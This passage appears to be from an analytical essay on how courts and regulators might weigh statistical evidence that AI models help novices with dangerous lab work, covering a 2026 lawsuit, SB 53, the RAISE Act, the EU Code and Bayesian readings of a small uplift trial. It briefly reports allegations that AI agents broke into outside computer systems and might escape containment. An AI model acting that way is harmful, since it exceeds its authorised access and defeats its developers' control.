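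California's own courts use a looser test. They weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, as long as the plaintiff has at least some possibility of winning. This comes closer to Kaplow's surgeon, since a judge can consider the size of a possible catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider how withdrawing or delaying a model would harm the developer and its users.

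A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, so the plaintiff must first prove the underlying violation. For most claims, the standard is again a preponderance of the evidence.

### Review of an agency's decision

If an agency restricted a model because of an uplift trial, the developer could challenge the decision in court. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, judges ask whether the decision was arbitrary or, after certain formal hearings, whether substantial evidence supported it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. This standard is lower than a preponderance of the evidence, because reasonable people can read the same inconclusive trial differently.

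The agency therefore has an advantage when the evidence is mixed. It would have much the same advantage if it reviewed the trial, declined to act, and was challenged by a safety group. But the agency must explain its decision. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The government had relied on doubts about whether the belts would save lives, and the Court said that reciting "substantial uncertainty" was not enough. An agency with a trial like Active Site's would have to explain why the trial's wide interval did or did not justify a restriction.

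### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court in San Francisco. The groups are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The case is the closest yet to a trial of whether frontier AI models, the most capable ones, are too dangerous to develop.

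The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to forbid unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they want the court to find five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could contribute to a catastrophe
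- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling by that date.

Uplift matters most to the claim about catastrophic risks. Public Citizen's press release announcing the suit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), refers to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) instead rely on accounts of AI agents that broke into outside computer systems and on company leaders' statements about the dangers of their own technology. One of those leaders, Anthropic's chief executive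 Dario Amodei, put the risk of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

Whether a 25% risk can satisfy a standard that requires more than 50% depends on which fact the plaintiffs have to prove. If they had to prove that a catastrophe will happen, 25% would be too low. If they have to prove that a product poses a catastrophic risk, the court could find it more probable than not that a 25% risk exists, and then decide whether the law allows a company to take it. An executive's estimate is relevant to that finding, but it is weak evidence about how much a model helps someone make a weapon, because it covers every way in which AI might go wrong.

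The plaintiffs could add the results on written tasks, where AI multiplied novices' odds of success by about four. The companies could answer with Active Site's null result. Because the plaintiffs have the burden, the companies would only need to leave the judge unpersuaded, not prove that uplift is zero. The plaintiffs could also win without evidence of uplift, for example on the hacking claim, since an AI agent that breaks into a computer by itself is not helping a human attacker.

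### What California's SB 53 requires

No state or European rule discussed here sets a percentage or p-value that would legally establish uplift. *California SB 53* (2025), a law for developers of frontier models, comes close to describing uplift. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. One listed route is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

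SB 53's definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the control arm of an uplift trial, but not exactly. In Zhang's study, part of AI's benefit may have come from finding the right source quickly. A trial counts that as uplift, but a developer could argue that SB 53 excludes it because the information was already public. The words "expert-level assistance" also describe the quality of the help, so a model might qualify even if most beginners failed to make use of it.

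Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They do not have to run an uplift trial, use a control group or reach any level of statistical significance. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

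Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 names no standard of proof, so the state's usual civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, should apply.

The law sets standards of proof for whistleblower retaliation claims, but these don't apply to uplift. An employee who claims retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that protected activity, such as reporting a danger, contributed to the company's action. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

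The whistleblower rules set a lower threshold that could matter for uplift. They protect safety staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who reported a worrying but statistically non-significant trial result might well meet that test, even though a plaintiff could not win a suit for damages with the same result.

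### New York and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amended Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for public information, and it also sets no standard of proof or statistical test for uplift. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and developers can still argue that another person or factor caused the harm. A new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication, and could use that power to ask for more detail about uplift trials.

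The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Before putting a model on the market, developers who sign must identify and analyse serious risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says signatories may use human uplift studies as one type of evaluation and must estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk.

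Under the Code, each developer describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so there is no common threshold for uplift. One developer could use the 5% significance level and another a credible interval, as long as each could defend its choice to the EU's AI Office.

European law puts more of the initial burden on developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic (large-scale) risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer that disagrees has to contest the presumption. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the EU's Code of Practice asked for a quicker and more reliable way to do so. The Code expects developers to use state-of-the-art safety measures unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which few small trials could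 do. It also refers to the precautionary principle, which can justify action while the science is incomplete.

### Could federal law replace the state rules?

Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by the time of the November suit, when Swenson wrote that it had "stopped short" of regulating the technology. That may change, because Democrats who want more regulation won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms.

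The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note, mentions an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. The Justice Department has also joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose a state law, but it does not repeal the law. A federal statute could override (pre-empt) state rules. Under its own terms, SB 53 will not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Whether a federal statute also blocked negligence and product-liability suits would depend on its wording.

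## Is the 5% significance level a standard of proof?

Lawyers and judges have often misread the p-value when comparing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with the civil standard of proof, which is a little over 50%. They subtract the 5% from 100% and treat a significant result as 95% certain, which would mean that a court insisting on significance demands far more than the law does. This argument would suit a plaintiff suing an AI company on the evidence of an uplift trial that narrowly missed significance. Despite the misreading, the argument reflects a real mismatch between significance tests and civil trials.

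### Giles v. Wyeth and the ephedra litigation

Jeff Giles, aged 46, killed himself in 2002 after taking three pills of the antidepressant Effexor. His widow sued the manufacturer, Wyeth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed 372 antidepressant trials with nearly 100,000 participants and found no overall effect on suicidality in adults. The widow's lawyers pointed to the 45 to 54 age group, whose odds of suicidal behaviour were 2.29 times as high on the drugs as on a placebo (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 7.14, p = 0.15). According to Judge Gilbert's 2007 opinion in *Giles v. Wyeth, Inc*, the lawyers admitted that the p-value was three times the usual threshold, but said it represented "85% certainty, which meets any conceivable concept of preponderance of the evidence".

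Wyeth replied by citing the federal judges' reference manual, which calls it a common error to equate the significance level with the burden of proof. But according to the judge, Wyeth also took the p-value to mean "a 15% possibility that the results were due to chance", which is the same misreading used for the opposite purpose.

Gilbert called the age-group figures "cherry-picked" and did not adopt the 85%. The widow's experts could testify because they had other evidence, including clinical experience and a review of 702 trials. The review's estimate of 2.28 was almost identical, but its interval of 1.14 to 4.55 excluded 1. The jury found for Wyeth after a three-week trial. *Wyeth obtains defense verdict in product liability litigation involving antidepressant Effexor* (2009), a note by Wyeth's lawyers at Jones Day, says the jury took three hours to decide.

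Two years before Gilbert's ruling, another federal judge, Judge Rakoff, had accepted a version of the widow's argument in *In re Ephedra Products Liability Litigation* (2005). The case involved about 500 claims over ephedra, a plant extract in weight-loss supplements. The one study of ephedra and bleeding strokes had found more than five times the risk among people who took over 32 milligrams a day, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 41.33. The researchers had questioned 702 stroke patients and 1,376 other people, only three of whom had taken that much. As in Active Site's trial, a large sample contained very few of the events that mattered. The defendants wanted the plaintiffs' experts excluded because no controlled study had produced a significant result.

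Rakoff refused and declined to raise the plaintiffs' burden of proof. He explained P = 0.05 as a one-in-twenty chance that sampling error caused the apparent risk, and noted that plaintiffs need only show that causation is more probable than not. In a footnote, he suggested that the civil standard "might be likened to P<.5". Taken literally, that would be a very weak test. In a one-tailed test, P falls below 0.5 whenever the exposed group does even slightly worse than the unexposed group, so about half of all studies of a harmless product would pass.

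Rakoff also had a practical argument that does not depend on what a p-value means. The FDA had reported an estimate that an adequate study would take four to eight years and cost $2 million to $4 million a year, and its ban on ephedra had by then made such a study almost impossible. Rakoff therefore let the experts say that ephedra "may be a contributing cause" of strokes and cardiac injury in some people, provided they added that the science had not definitively proved it.

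Many other courts have read p-values this way. Tortini's *Scientific illiteracy among the judiciary*, a scathing blog post, traces the habit to Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), in which a federal appeals court contrasted the 95% certainty required for scientific fact with the 51% required in civil litigation. In 2011 a judge handling claims over the diabetes drug Avandia took a p-value of 0.08 to mean a 92% likelihood that the difference between two groups was not due to chance.

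### Why the subtraction fails

Subtracting a p-value from 100% to get the probability of an effect commits the transposition fallacy, because the p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect and is not the probability that there is none. *Pernicious P-Values* (Browne, 2017) illustrates the error with chimpanzees. Almost all of them have two arms and two legs, but this does not mean that an animal with two arms and two legs is almost certainly a chimpanzee.

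Judges usually catch the mistake in DNA cases, where it is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and one person in 10,000 would match by coincidence. In a city of a million people, about 100 would match, so the DNA alone makes the suspect one of about 100 candidates. The fallacy is to conclude that the chance the suspect is innocent is one in 10,000. The US Supreme Court explained this in McDaniel v. Brown (2010). But in Berghuis v. Smith, a jury-selection case decided the same year, it described statistical analysis as a way to find the probability that a disparity is due to chance, as Kaye and Stern point out.

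We also need the base rate, meaning how often the claim is true among cases of this kind. Suppose 1,000 uplift trials each test a different model. Each trial has a 5% chance of a significant result if the model gives no uplift, and 50% power if it does.

| Models that really give uplift | Significant results with real uplift | Significant results without uplift | Probability of uplift, given a significant result |
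|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 25 | about 48 | 34% |

The significance level is 5% in every row, but the probability that uplift is real ranges from 34% to 98%. It would be 95% only if about 655 of the 1,000 models gave uplift. In the last row, a significant result would not even meet the civil standard.

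The subtraction roughly works if an analyst starts with no leaning between benefit and harm and gives no special weight to an effect of exactly zero. The probability that the effect is positive is then close to one minus the one-tailed p-value. In the invented trial of 200 people, for example, the one-tailed p-value was 0.10, and the analyst with no prior view put the probability of uplift at about 89%. On the same assumption, the Giles figures would have supported a probability of about 92%, because the p-value of 0.15 was two-tailed and the one-tailed value is half that. But nobody who knew the FDA's overall finding would have started with no leaning. A party that relies on this assumption should have to defend it openly.

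### The choice built into the 5% level

Rakoff was right that scientists and civil courts balance errors differently. A fixed 5% level limits the rate of false positives but not of false negatives. If the true effect were a doubling of the success rate, the hypothetical trial would miss it about 50% of the time, which is ten times its false-positive rate. That imbalance may suit scientists who can wait for a larger study, but a court has to decide now, and wrongly turning away an injured person is also an error.

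In court, a false positive is a wrong finding for the plaintiff and a false negative is a wrong finding for the defendant. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the plaintiff's claim is true. If the court finds for the plaintiff, it errs with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. If it finds for the defendant, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Finding for the plaintiff is the cheaper choice once p exceeds a threshold, p*:

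p* = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the preponderance standard. If a false positive is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, the top of the range that most judges in the Fatico survey gave for clear and convincing evidence. A threshold of 95% would mean a wrong finding against a defendant is 19 times as bad as a wrong finding against a plaintiff, which is not how civil law treats an ordinary claim for damages. If a false negative is worse, which is the assumption behind precautionary rules, the threshold is below 50%.

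The formula includes only the harm from deciding this one case wrongly. Kaplow objects that verdicts also affect later behavior, so the best threshold depends on the trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging useful conduct. For AI developers, it would depend on how many dangerous releases a rule would prevent and how many harmless ones it would discourage. Those quantities have little to do with whether the two kinds of error are equally regrettable, so the formula explains the traditional standards better than it justifies them.

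Still, 5% significance is not a higher bar than the preponderance. In the last row of the table of 1,000 trials, the significance test is easier to pass. But where other evidence is already strong, a claim can be more probable than not even though the trial's result is not significant. The p-value and p* measure different things, so a court needs a way to convert the trial's data into a probability it can compare with p*.

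### Confidence intervals as a measure of persuasion

Kaye (1983), in *Statistical Significance and the Burden of Persuasion*, took up the problem because courts and agencies were unsure whether they had to follow scientists' standards when weighing statistical evidence. Kaye also saw grounds for doubting whether experts should be allowed to testify that data are "significant".

Neil Cohen, a law professor, then proposed in *Confidence in Probability* that courts use confidence intervals. Six heads in ten tosses and 600,000 heads in a million both suggest that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the million tosses are much better evidence. Cohen therefore wanted the whole interval, not just the best estimate, to lie above the legal threshold. In one of his examples, a seller has to prove that a lost computer chip worked, and 51 of 100 chips sampled from the same batch did. The estimate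 of 51% is above the civil threshold, but the interval goes down to about 43%, so the seller loses.

Kaye (1987) replied in *Apples and Oranges* (Cornell Law Review) that the proposal is incoherent. The 95% is a property of the method. It does not measure how strongly a judge should believe a claim about this batch, which is what the burden of persuasion concerns.

Cohen recognized that 95% might be too strict for civil cases, and preferred to set the level so that false positives and false negatives were equally likely. Kaye replied that the law treats the two errors as equally serious, which is different from making them equally likely. To illustrate, he supposed that the chips came from one of two machines. Half of the bad machine's chips work, compared with 60% of the good machine's, and the bad machine makes twice as many batches. A court must decide from a sample of 100 chips which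 machine made the batch.

With the 5% level, the court would wrongly credit the good machine in 5% of bad batches and miss 34% of good ones, so it would be wrong in about 15% of all cases. With Cohen's equal error rates, roughly 16% and 15%, it would be wrong in about 16%. If the court instead decides which machine is more probable, given the sample and the machines' output, its error rates are 8% and 27%, and it is wrong in about 14% of cases. No rule does better when both errors are equally serious.

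The gaps between 14%, 15% and 16% are small, but Kaye's reasoning holds for other numbers. His rule is also the only one of the three that tests whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is the civil standard. Its weakness is that it needs a prior. A factory's output is easy to count, but nobody knows what share of AI models give attackers real help, and two jurors may start from very different guesses.

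The reply also doesn't answer Cohen's worry about thin evidence. Kaye would address it by counting thin evidence against a party who could easily have produced more. That seems a sensible rule for uplift cases, because a developer can run another trial far more easily than a victim can.

### Likelihood ratios

Burtis, Gelbach and Kobayashi (2017), in *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance*, argue that fixed significance levels generally do not match existing legal standards or the best possible ones. They note that in Matrixx v. Siracusano the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test of what companies must tell investors, but that courts still use fixed levels in other contexts. They propose using likelihood-ratio tests instead. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by their probability if the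 claim is false. Kaplow (2024) observes that such ratios are much more familiar in medicine than in law.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The standard of proof changes only how high the final odds must be. They must exceed 1 to 1 for a threshold of 50%, or 3 to 1 for 75%. If a result lies z standard errors from no effect, its likelihood ratio against no effect is at most e^(z²/2), which it reaches when the claimed effect equals the observed one. The table applies this maximum, the most favourable case for a plaintiff, to the two drug cases and to a result exactly at the 5% significance level.

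| Result | Two-tailed p-value | Highest likelihood ratio | Prior probability needed to reach 50% | Prior probability needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giles, ages 45 to 54 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 27% | 52% |
| Ephedra and stroke | 0.07 | 4.9 | 17% | 38% |
| Exactly at the threshold | 0.05 | 6.8 | 13% | 31% |

If the other evidence had already made it 20% probable that ephedra causes strokes, the non-significant study could have raised the probability to about 55%. Rakoff's ruling is therefore easier to defend than his account of p-values. The Giles figures are weaker evidence. If the claim and its denial start out equally probable, the figures raise the claim's probability to 73% at most, not 85%. Even a p-value near 0.05 "taken by itself offers only weak evidence", according to the American Statistical Association, as quoted by Kaye and Stern.

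Likelihood ratios suit courts because an expert can report the ratio and leave the prior to the judge or jury. However, the ratio depends on how large an effect the plaintiff alleges, and a plaintiff who waits for the results can allege whatever effect fits them best. The calculation also does not correct for cherry-picking, so a ratio of 2.8 will overstate the strength of the evidence if a lawyer searched several age groups for the one with the worst results.

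Gelbach and Kobayashi (2018), in *Legal Sufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, reach a simpler rule for the common case of a normally distributed estimate: the evidence is legally sufficient when it fits the position of the party relying on it. For an analyst with no prior leaning, the probability of a positive effect exceeds 50% whenever the estimate is positive. This rule is close to Rakoff's P < 0.5 and has the same drawback. A tiny pilot and a trial of thousands would both pass if their estimates fit the party's position, although a jury could still give the pilot less weight.

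### Comparing the two sides' accounts

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, drops the 50% threshold. Instead, the factfinder compares the plaintiff's account of what happened with the defendant's and chooses the more probable one. Cheng proposed this partly to solve a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose a victim shows a 60% probability that a developer was careless and a 60% probability that its model made an attack possible, and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is only 36%, so a strict 50% rule would reject the claim even though each part passes the threshold. Under Cheng's approach the victim wins, because each rival account is less probable: the developer was careless but the model did not make the attack possible (24%), the developer was careful but the model did make it possible (24%), or the developer was careful and the model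 did not make it possible (16%).

This fits how lawyers argue, and it explains why courts welcome epidemiology. A well-run study is much more likely to find raised risk if a substance is harmful than if it is harmless. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model gives any uplift, the comparison gives the same result as the 50% rule. The two can differ when the defendant has several possible answers to the claim. In the example, the developer loses although there is a 64% probability that at least one part of the victim's claim is false. Kevin Clermont, another critic whom Cheng cites, says that current law does not oblige a defendant to offer a competing account. Cheng replies that jurors would construct one anyway.

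Cheng also starts both sides at even odds, for fairness, so the plaintiff needs only a likelihood ratio above 1. Richard Friedman had objected that a claim does not become as likely as not just because someone makes it, and Cheng concedes that the approach neglects base rates. In Kaye's example of the two machines, requiring a likelihood ratio above 1 leads to the same decisions as Cohen's equal error rates, so the court would be wrong in about 16% of cases. It could reduce that to 14% by taking account of how many batches each machine makes.

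## What does a small trial's interval prove under each standard?

Both civil standards depend on how probable a fact is, which a confidence interval does not measure. A court can still make a rough estimate of that probability from Active Site's published intervals if it states what it believed before seeing them. The estimates vary widely for the claim that AI helped beginners at all, but stay well below 50% for the claim that AI doubled a beginner's chances of success.

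### From an interval to a probability

A published interval gives two points on a curve. To find the probability of any other claim, an analyst has to assume the curve's shape. For a risk ratio, analysts commonly assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve. This fits Active Site's main result reasonably well, because the published estimate of 0.790 lies almost exactly in the middle of its interval on the log scale.

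The main result, for completing all three core tasks, has an interval of 0.237 to 2.624. The middle of the curve is the square root of the two limits multiplied together:

√(0.237 × 2.624) ≈ 0.79

A 95% interval covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side, or 3.92 in all, so the width of the interval gives the standard deviation of the log ratio:

ln(2.624 / 0.237) / 3.92 ≈ 0.61

If AI at least doubles the success rate, the ratio is 2 or more. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and the logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24, so they are 0.93 apart, or about 1.5 standard deviations. Between 6% and 7% of a normal curve lies above that point, so the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is between 6% and 7%. The same steps give a probability of about 35% that the ratio is above 1 and about 15% that it is above 1.5.

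These percentages, and those in the tables below, are approximations derived from the published intervals. Hong and colleagues did not report them.

Reading the curve as a set of probabilities implicitly assumes that every value of the log ratio was equally plausible before the trial, which statisticians call a flat prior. Kaye and Stern warn that the 95% describes the interval as a whole and does not make values near the centre more probable than values near the ends. Adding the flat prior turns the interval into a bell-shaped set of probabilities. A federal court in California skipped this step in Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service (2018) when it wrote that the actual value was 95 percent likely to lie inside the interval.

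Kaye and Stern also caution that normal-curve intervals may work badly for very small quantities, and only nine people completed Active Site's core tasks. A calculation from the raw counts, which starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each arm, gives probabilities of about 37% for any uplift, 16% for a ratio above 1.5 and 7% for a doubling. The normal approximation is therefore accurate enough to compare with such loose standards.

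### One trial, several verdicts

The next table applies the method to five of Active Site's results. The rough thresholds are again 50% for a preponderance of the evidence and 75% for clear and convincing evidence.

| Result | Any uplift (ratio above 1) | Ratio above 1.5 | Ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, pre-registered result | 35% | 15% | 6–7% |
| Core tasks, pooled model | 78% | 30% | 7% |
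| "Typical" task, pooled model | 85% | 41% | 13% |
| Growing cells | 96% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| Producing the virus | 87% | 53% | 25% |

On the pre-registered result, the probability of any uplift is about 35%, so a plaintiff who has to prove any uplift loses under both standards. On the pooled model it is about 78%, and the same plaintiff wins under both, though only narrowly under the higher one. Hong and colleagues report 77.8% for that model, which supports the approximation. The margin over 75% is too small to matter, since that threshold comes from the ten judges in the Fatico survey and a slightly different model could remove the margin. But the difference between 35% and 78% changes the outcome under both standards, and it comes entirely from how the analyst treats the data from the same 153 people. A judge might also refuse to admit an analysis chosen after the results were known.

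Whether a trial proves a claim depends as much on the claim as on the analysis. The claim that AI gives beginners some help is probable on four of the five rows, while the claim that it doubles their chances is improbable on all five. The difference is clearest for growing cells, where the interval is narrow. AI very probably helped with that task but almost certainly did not double the success rate. If a legal rule depends on whether a model "materially" contributes to a danger, someone has to define how large a material contribution is before the trial can settle the question.

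The company can use the same arithmetic. On the pre-registered result, the probability that the ratio is below 2 is about 93%.

A plaintiff's lawyer would notice the last row, the only one in the table that gives a probability above 50% that the ratio is at least 1.5. It is based on 14 successes with AI and nine without. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so part of the AI arm's lead may have carried over from the earlier task. Picking this row out of five results would be what the judge in Giles called cherry-picking.

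The result for growing cells was not statistically significant (p = 0.059), yet with a flat prior it easily clears both thresholds. Gelbach and Kobayashi conclude from similar calculations that the 5% level imposes a standard equivalent to clear and convincing evidence or even proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Their conclusion holds for someone who starts from a flat prior but not for someone who thinks real effects are rare, as the earlier example of 1,000 trials showed.

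*Estimation Evidence* (2020), a law review article, proposes making Gelbach and Kobayashi's rule the default in federal courts for credible studies. Under that rule, evidence suffices when it points towards the party offering it. Active Site's pre-registered estimate of 0.79 points towards the company, so it would not get a plaintiff's claim to a jury. The pooled estimate of 1.32 points towards the plaintiff and would get the claim to a jury if the court treats the pooled model as part of the credible study.

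### What the percentages leave out

All of these figures account only for chance. Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, separates three quantities that lawyers tend to treat as one. The "fact probability" describes the size of an effect, such as a risk ratio. The "sampling error probability" is the p-value. The "belief probability" is how strongly the factfinder believes the claim, and only this has to exceed 50%. Barnes sometimes commits the transposition fallacy when explaining the p-value, but the distinction between the three quantities is sound and useful here.

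A juror would have to consider everything that could make the trial misleading before converting the 78% into a belief probability. Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain materials and join the stages together. Barnes says that nobody can quantify such problems, and that they should lower the court's belief in the study's figure.

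A trial's flaws should make a court less sure of its uplift figure, but they do not all help the company's case. If people in the control arm secretly used chatbots, for instance, the measured benefit of AI would be too small. A court that only lowered the figure would be treating doubt about the study as evidence against uplift.

### Forecasts as a starting point

A flat prior treats a ratio between 50 and 100 as just as plausible as one between 1 and 2, which nobody who knew anything about laboratory work believed. Unusually, Active Site's trial has a record of what informed people did believe. In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about collecting predictions of the results.

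*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups are noisy.

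The median forecasts imply a risk ratio of 27/12, or 2.25. Suppose a juror starts from that ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and so is 95% sure that the ratio lies between about 0.8 and 6. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because we can't tell from the medians how sure each forecaster was.

Bayes' rule combines this prior with the trial by averaging their central values, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard deviation). The prior's precision is 1/0.5², or 4, and the trial's is 1/0.61², or about 2.7. On the log scale the prior is centred on 0.81 and the trial on −0.24:

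(4 × 0.81 − 2.7 × 0.24) / (4 + 2.7) ≈ 0.39

This is a ratio of about 1.5. The new standard deviation is one divided by the square root of the total precision, or about 0.39. This juror puts the probability of any uplift at 84%, based on the pre-registered result that gave 35% on a flat prior.

The table shows the same result with other priors. The "sceptical" prior, centred on a ratio of 1, is the one from the invented trial.

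| Prior | Any uplift | Ratio above 1.5 | Ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 35% | 15% | 6–7% |
| Sceptical | 42% | 6% | below 1% |
| Virologists (ratio 1.33) | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters (ratio 2) | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| All forecasters (ratio 2.25) | 84% | 49% | 22% |
| All forecasters, held half as firmly | 54% | 25% | 11% |

So depending on the prior, the claim that AI gives any uplift can fail the preponderance standard or pass the clear-and-convincing one. The choice of prior matters much less for the claim of a doubling. Under the all-forecasters prior, the probability of a doubling was about 59% before the trial and 22% after it. A doubling would remain more likely than not only if the prior were centred on a ratio of about 3.7, far above the median forecast. Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helps a little, but they are evidence against the large effect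 that many people expected.

A plaintiff could also combine the forecasts with the pooled model. That gives probabilities of about 94% for any uplift, 49% for a ratio above 1.5 and 14% for a doubling.

### How much weight can the forecasts bear?

The 84% depends heavily on how firmly the juror holds the forecasters' view. If the standard deviation of the prior is doubled to 1, as in the last row of the table, the probability of any uplift falls to 54%.

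The forecasters' later answers suggest that the looser prior is closer to their real opinion. Three months later, 65 of them answered a second survey after learning the results. They now expected 7% of an AI arm to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. If the control arm again managed 6.6%, a rate of 7% would mean a ratio of about 1.06. The firmer prior would have left them at about 1.5, and the looser one at about 1.05. This inference is rough, because the forecasts were for newer models and small differences matter at such low rates, but it makes 84% hard to defend as the forecasters' own conclusion.

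The forecasters' estimates of the wider danger moved less. Twenty-six of the 65 lowered their probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the median rose to 0.7%. In the forecasters' view, even a very large uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk of a catastrophe, so proof of uplift would fall well short of proof that an attack was likely.

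The ratio of 2.25 should also be treated with caution because dividing one median by another does not give the median of the ratios that individual forecasters had in mind. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, and they made a similar mistake when they planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. A juror who knew about these overestimates would start from a ratio below 2.25.

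All these priors also assume that AI has some effect, helpful or harmful. Many people would think it quite possible that the 2025 models made no practical difference to beginners at the bench. Suppose a juror thinks "no difference" and the forecasters' firmer prior are equally likely to be right. The pre-registered result is about 2.9 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is under the forecasters' prior. After the trial, this juror would put the probability of any uplift at about 22%, while a juror who accepted the same trial but used only the forecasters' prior would put it at 84%.

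### May a court use a prior like this?

A court that wants a probability needs a prior, and jurors with different experience will reach different probabilities, as Kaye accepts. Whether an expert witness may choose the prior for jurors is still disputed.

Jonah Gelbach, a law professor, raised this question in litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which plaintiffs said caused diabetes. In one large trial, 3.0% of the people taking the drug developed diabetes, compared with 2.6% of those taking a placebo. The hazard ratio, which is similar to a risk ratio but accounts for timing, was 1.15, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.44 and a p-value of about 0.25. The plaintiffs' own expert had testified that the trial could neither confirm nor rule out a raised risk at that dose. According to *Amicus Curious*, a hostile blog post from 2022, Gelbach's brief supporting the plaintiffs put the probability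 of a raised risk at 0.77.

The post objects that this figure depends on an even-odds prior that Gelbach had no right to assume. It also reports that the brief gave a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. With even prior odds, that ratio gives a probability of about 66%, while the flat-prior method used above gives about 88%. One trial has produced three probabilities, all above 50% and two above 75%. The federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of the expert's opinion about the lower dose without discussing Gelbach's argument.

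Like Cheng, Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, favoured starting at even odds. *Amicus Curious* replies that the law presumes a defendant not liable, so a plaintiff should start from zero and need evidence for any increase towards 50%. Taken literally, this cannot work because, as the post acknowledges, a prior of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule whatever the evidence.

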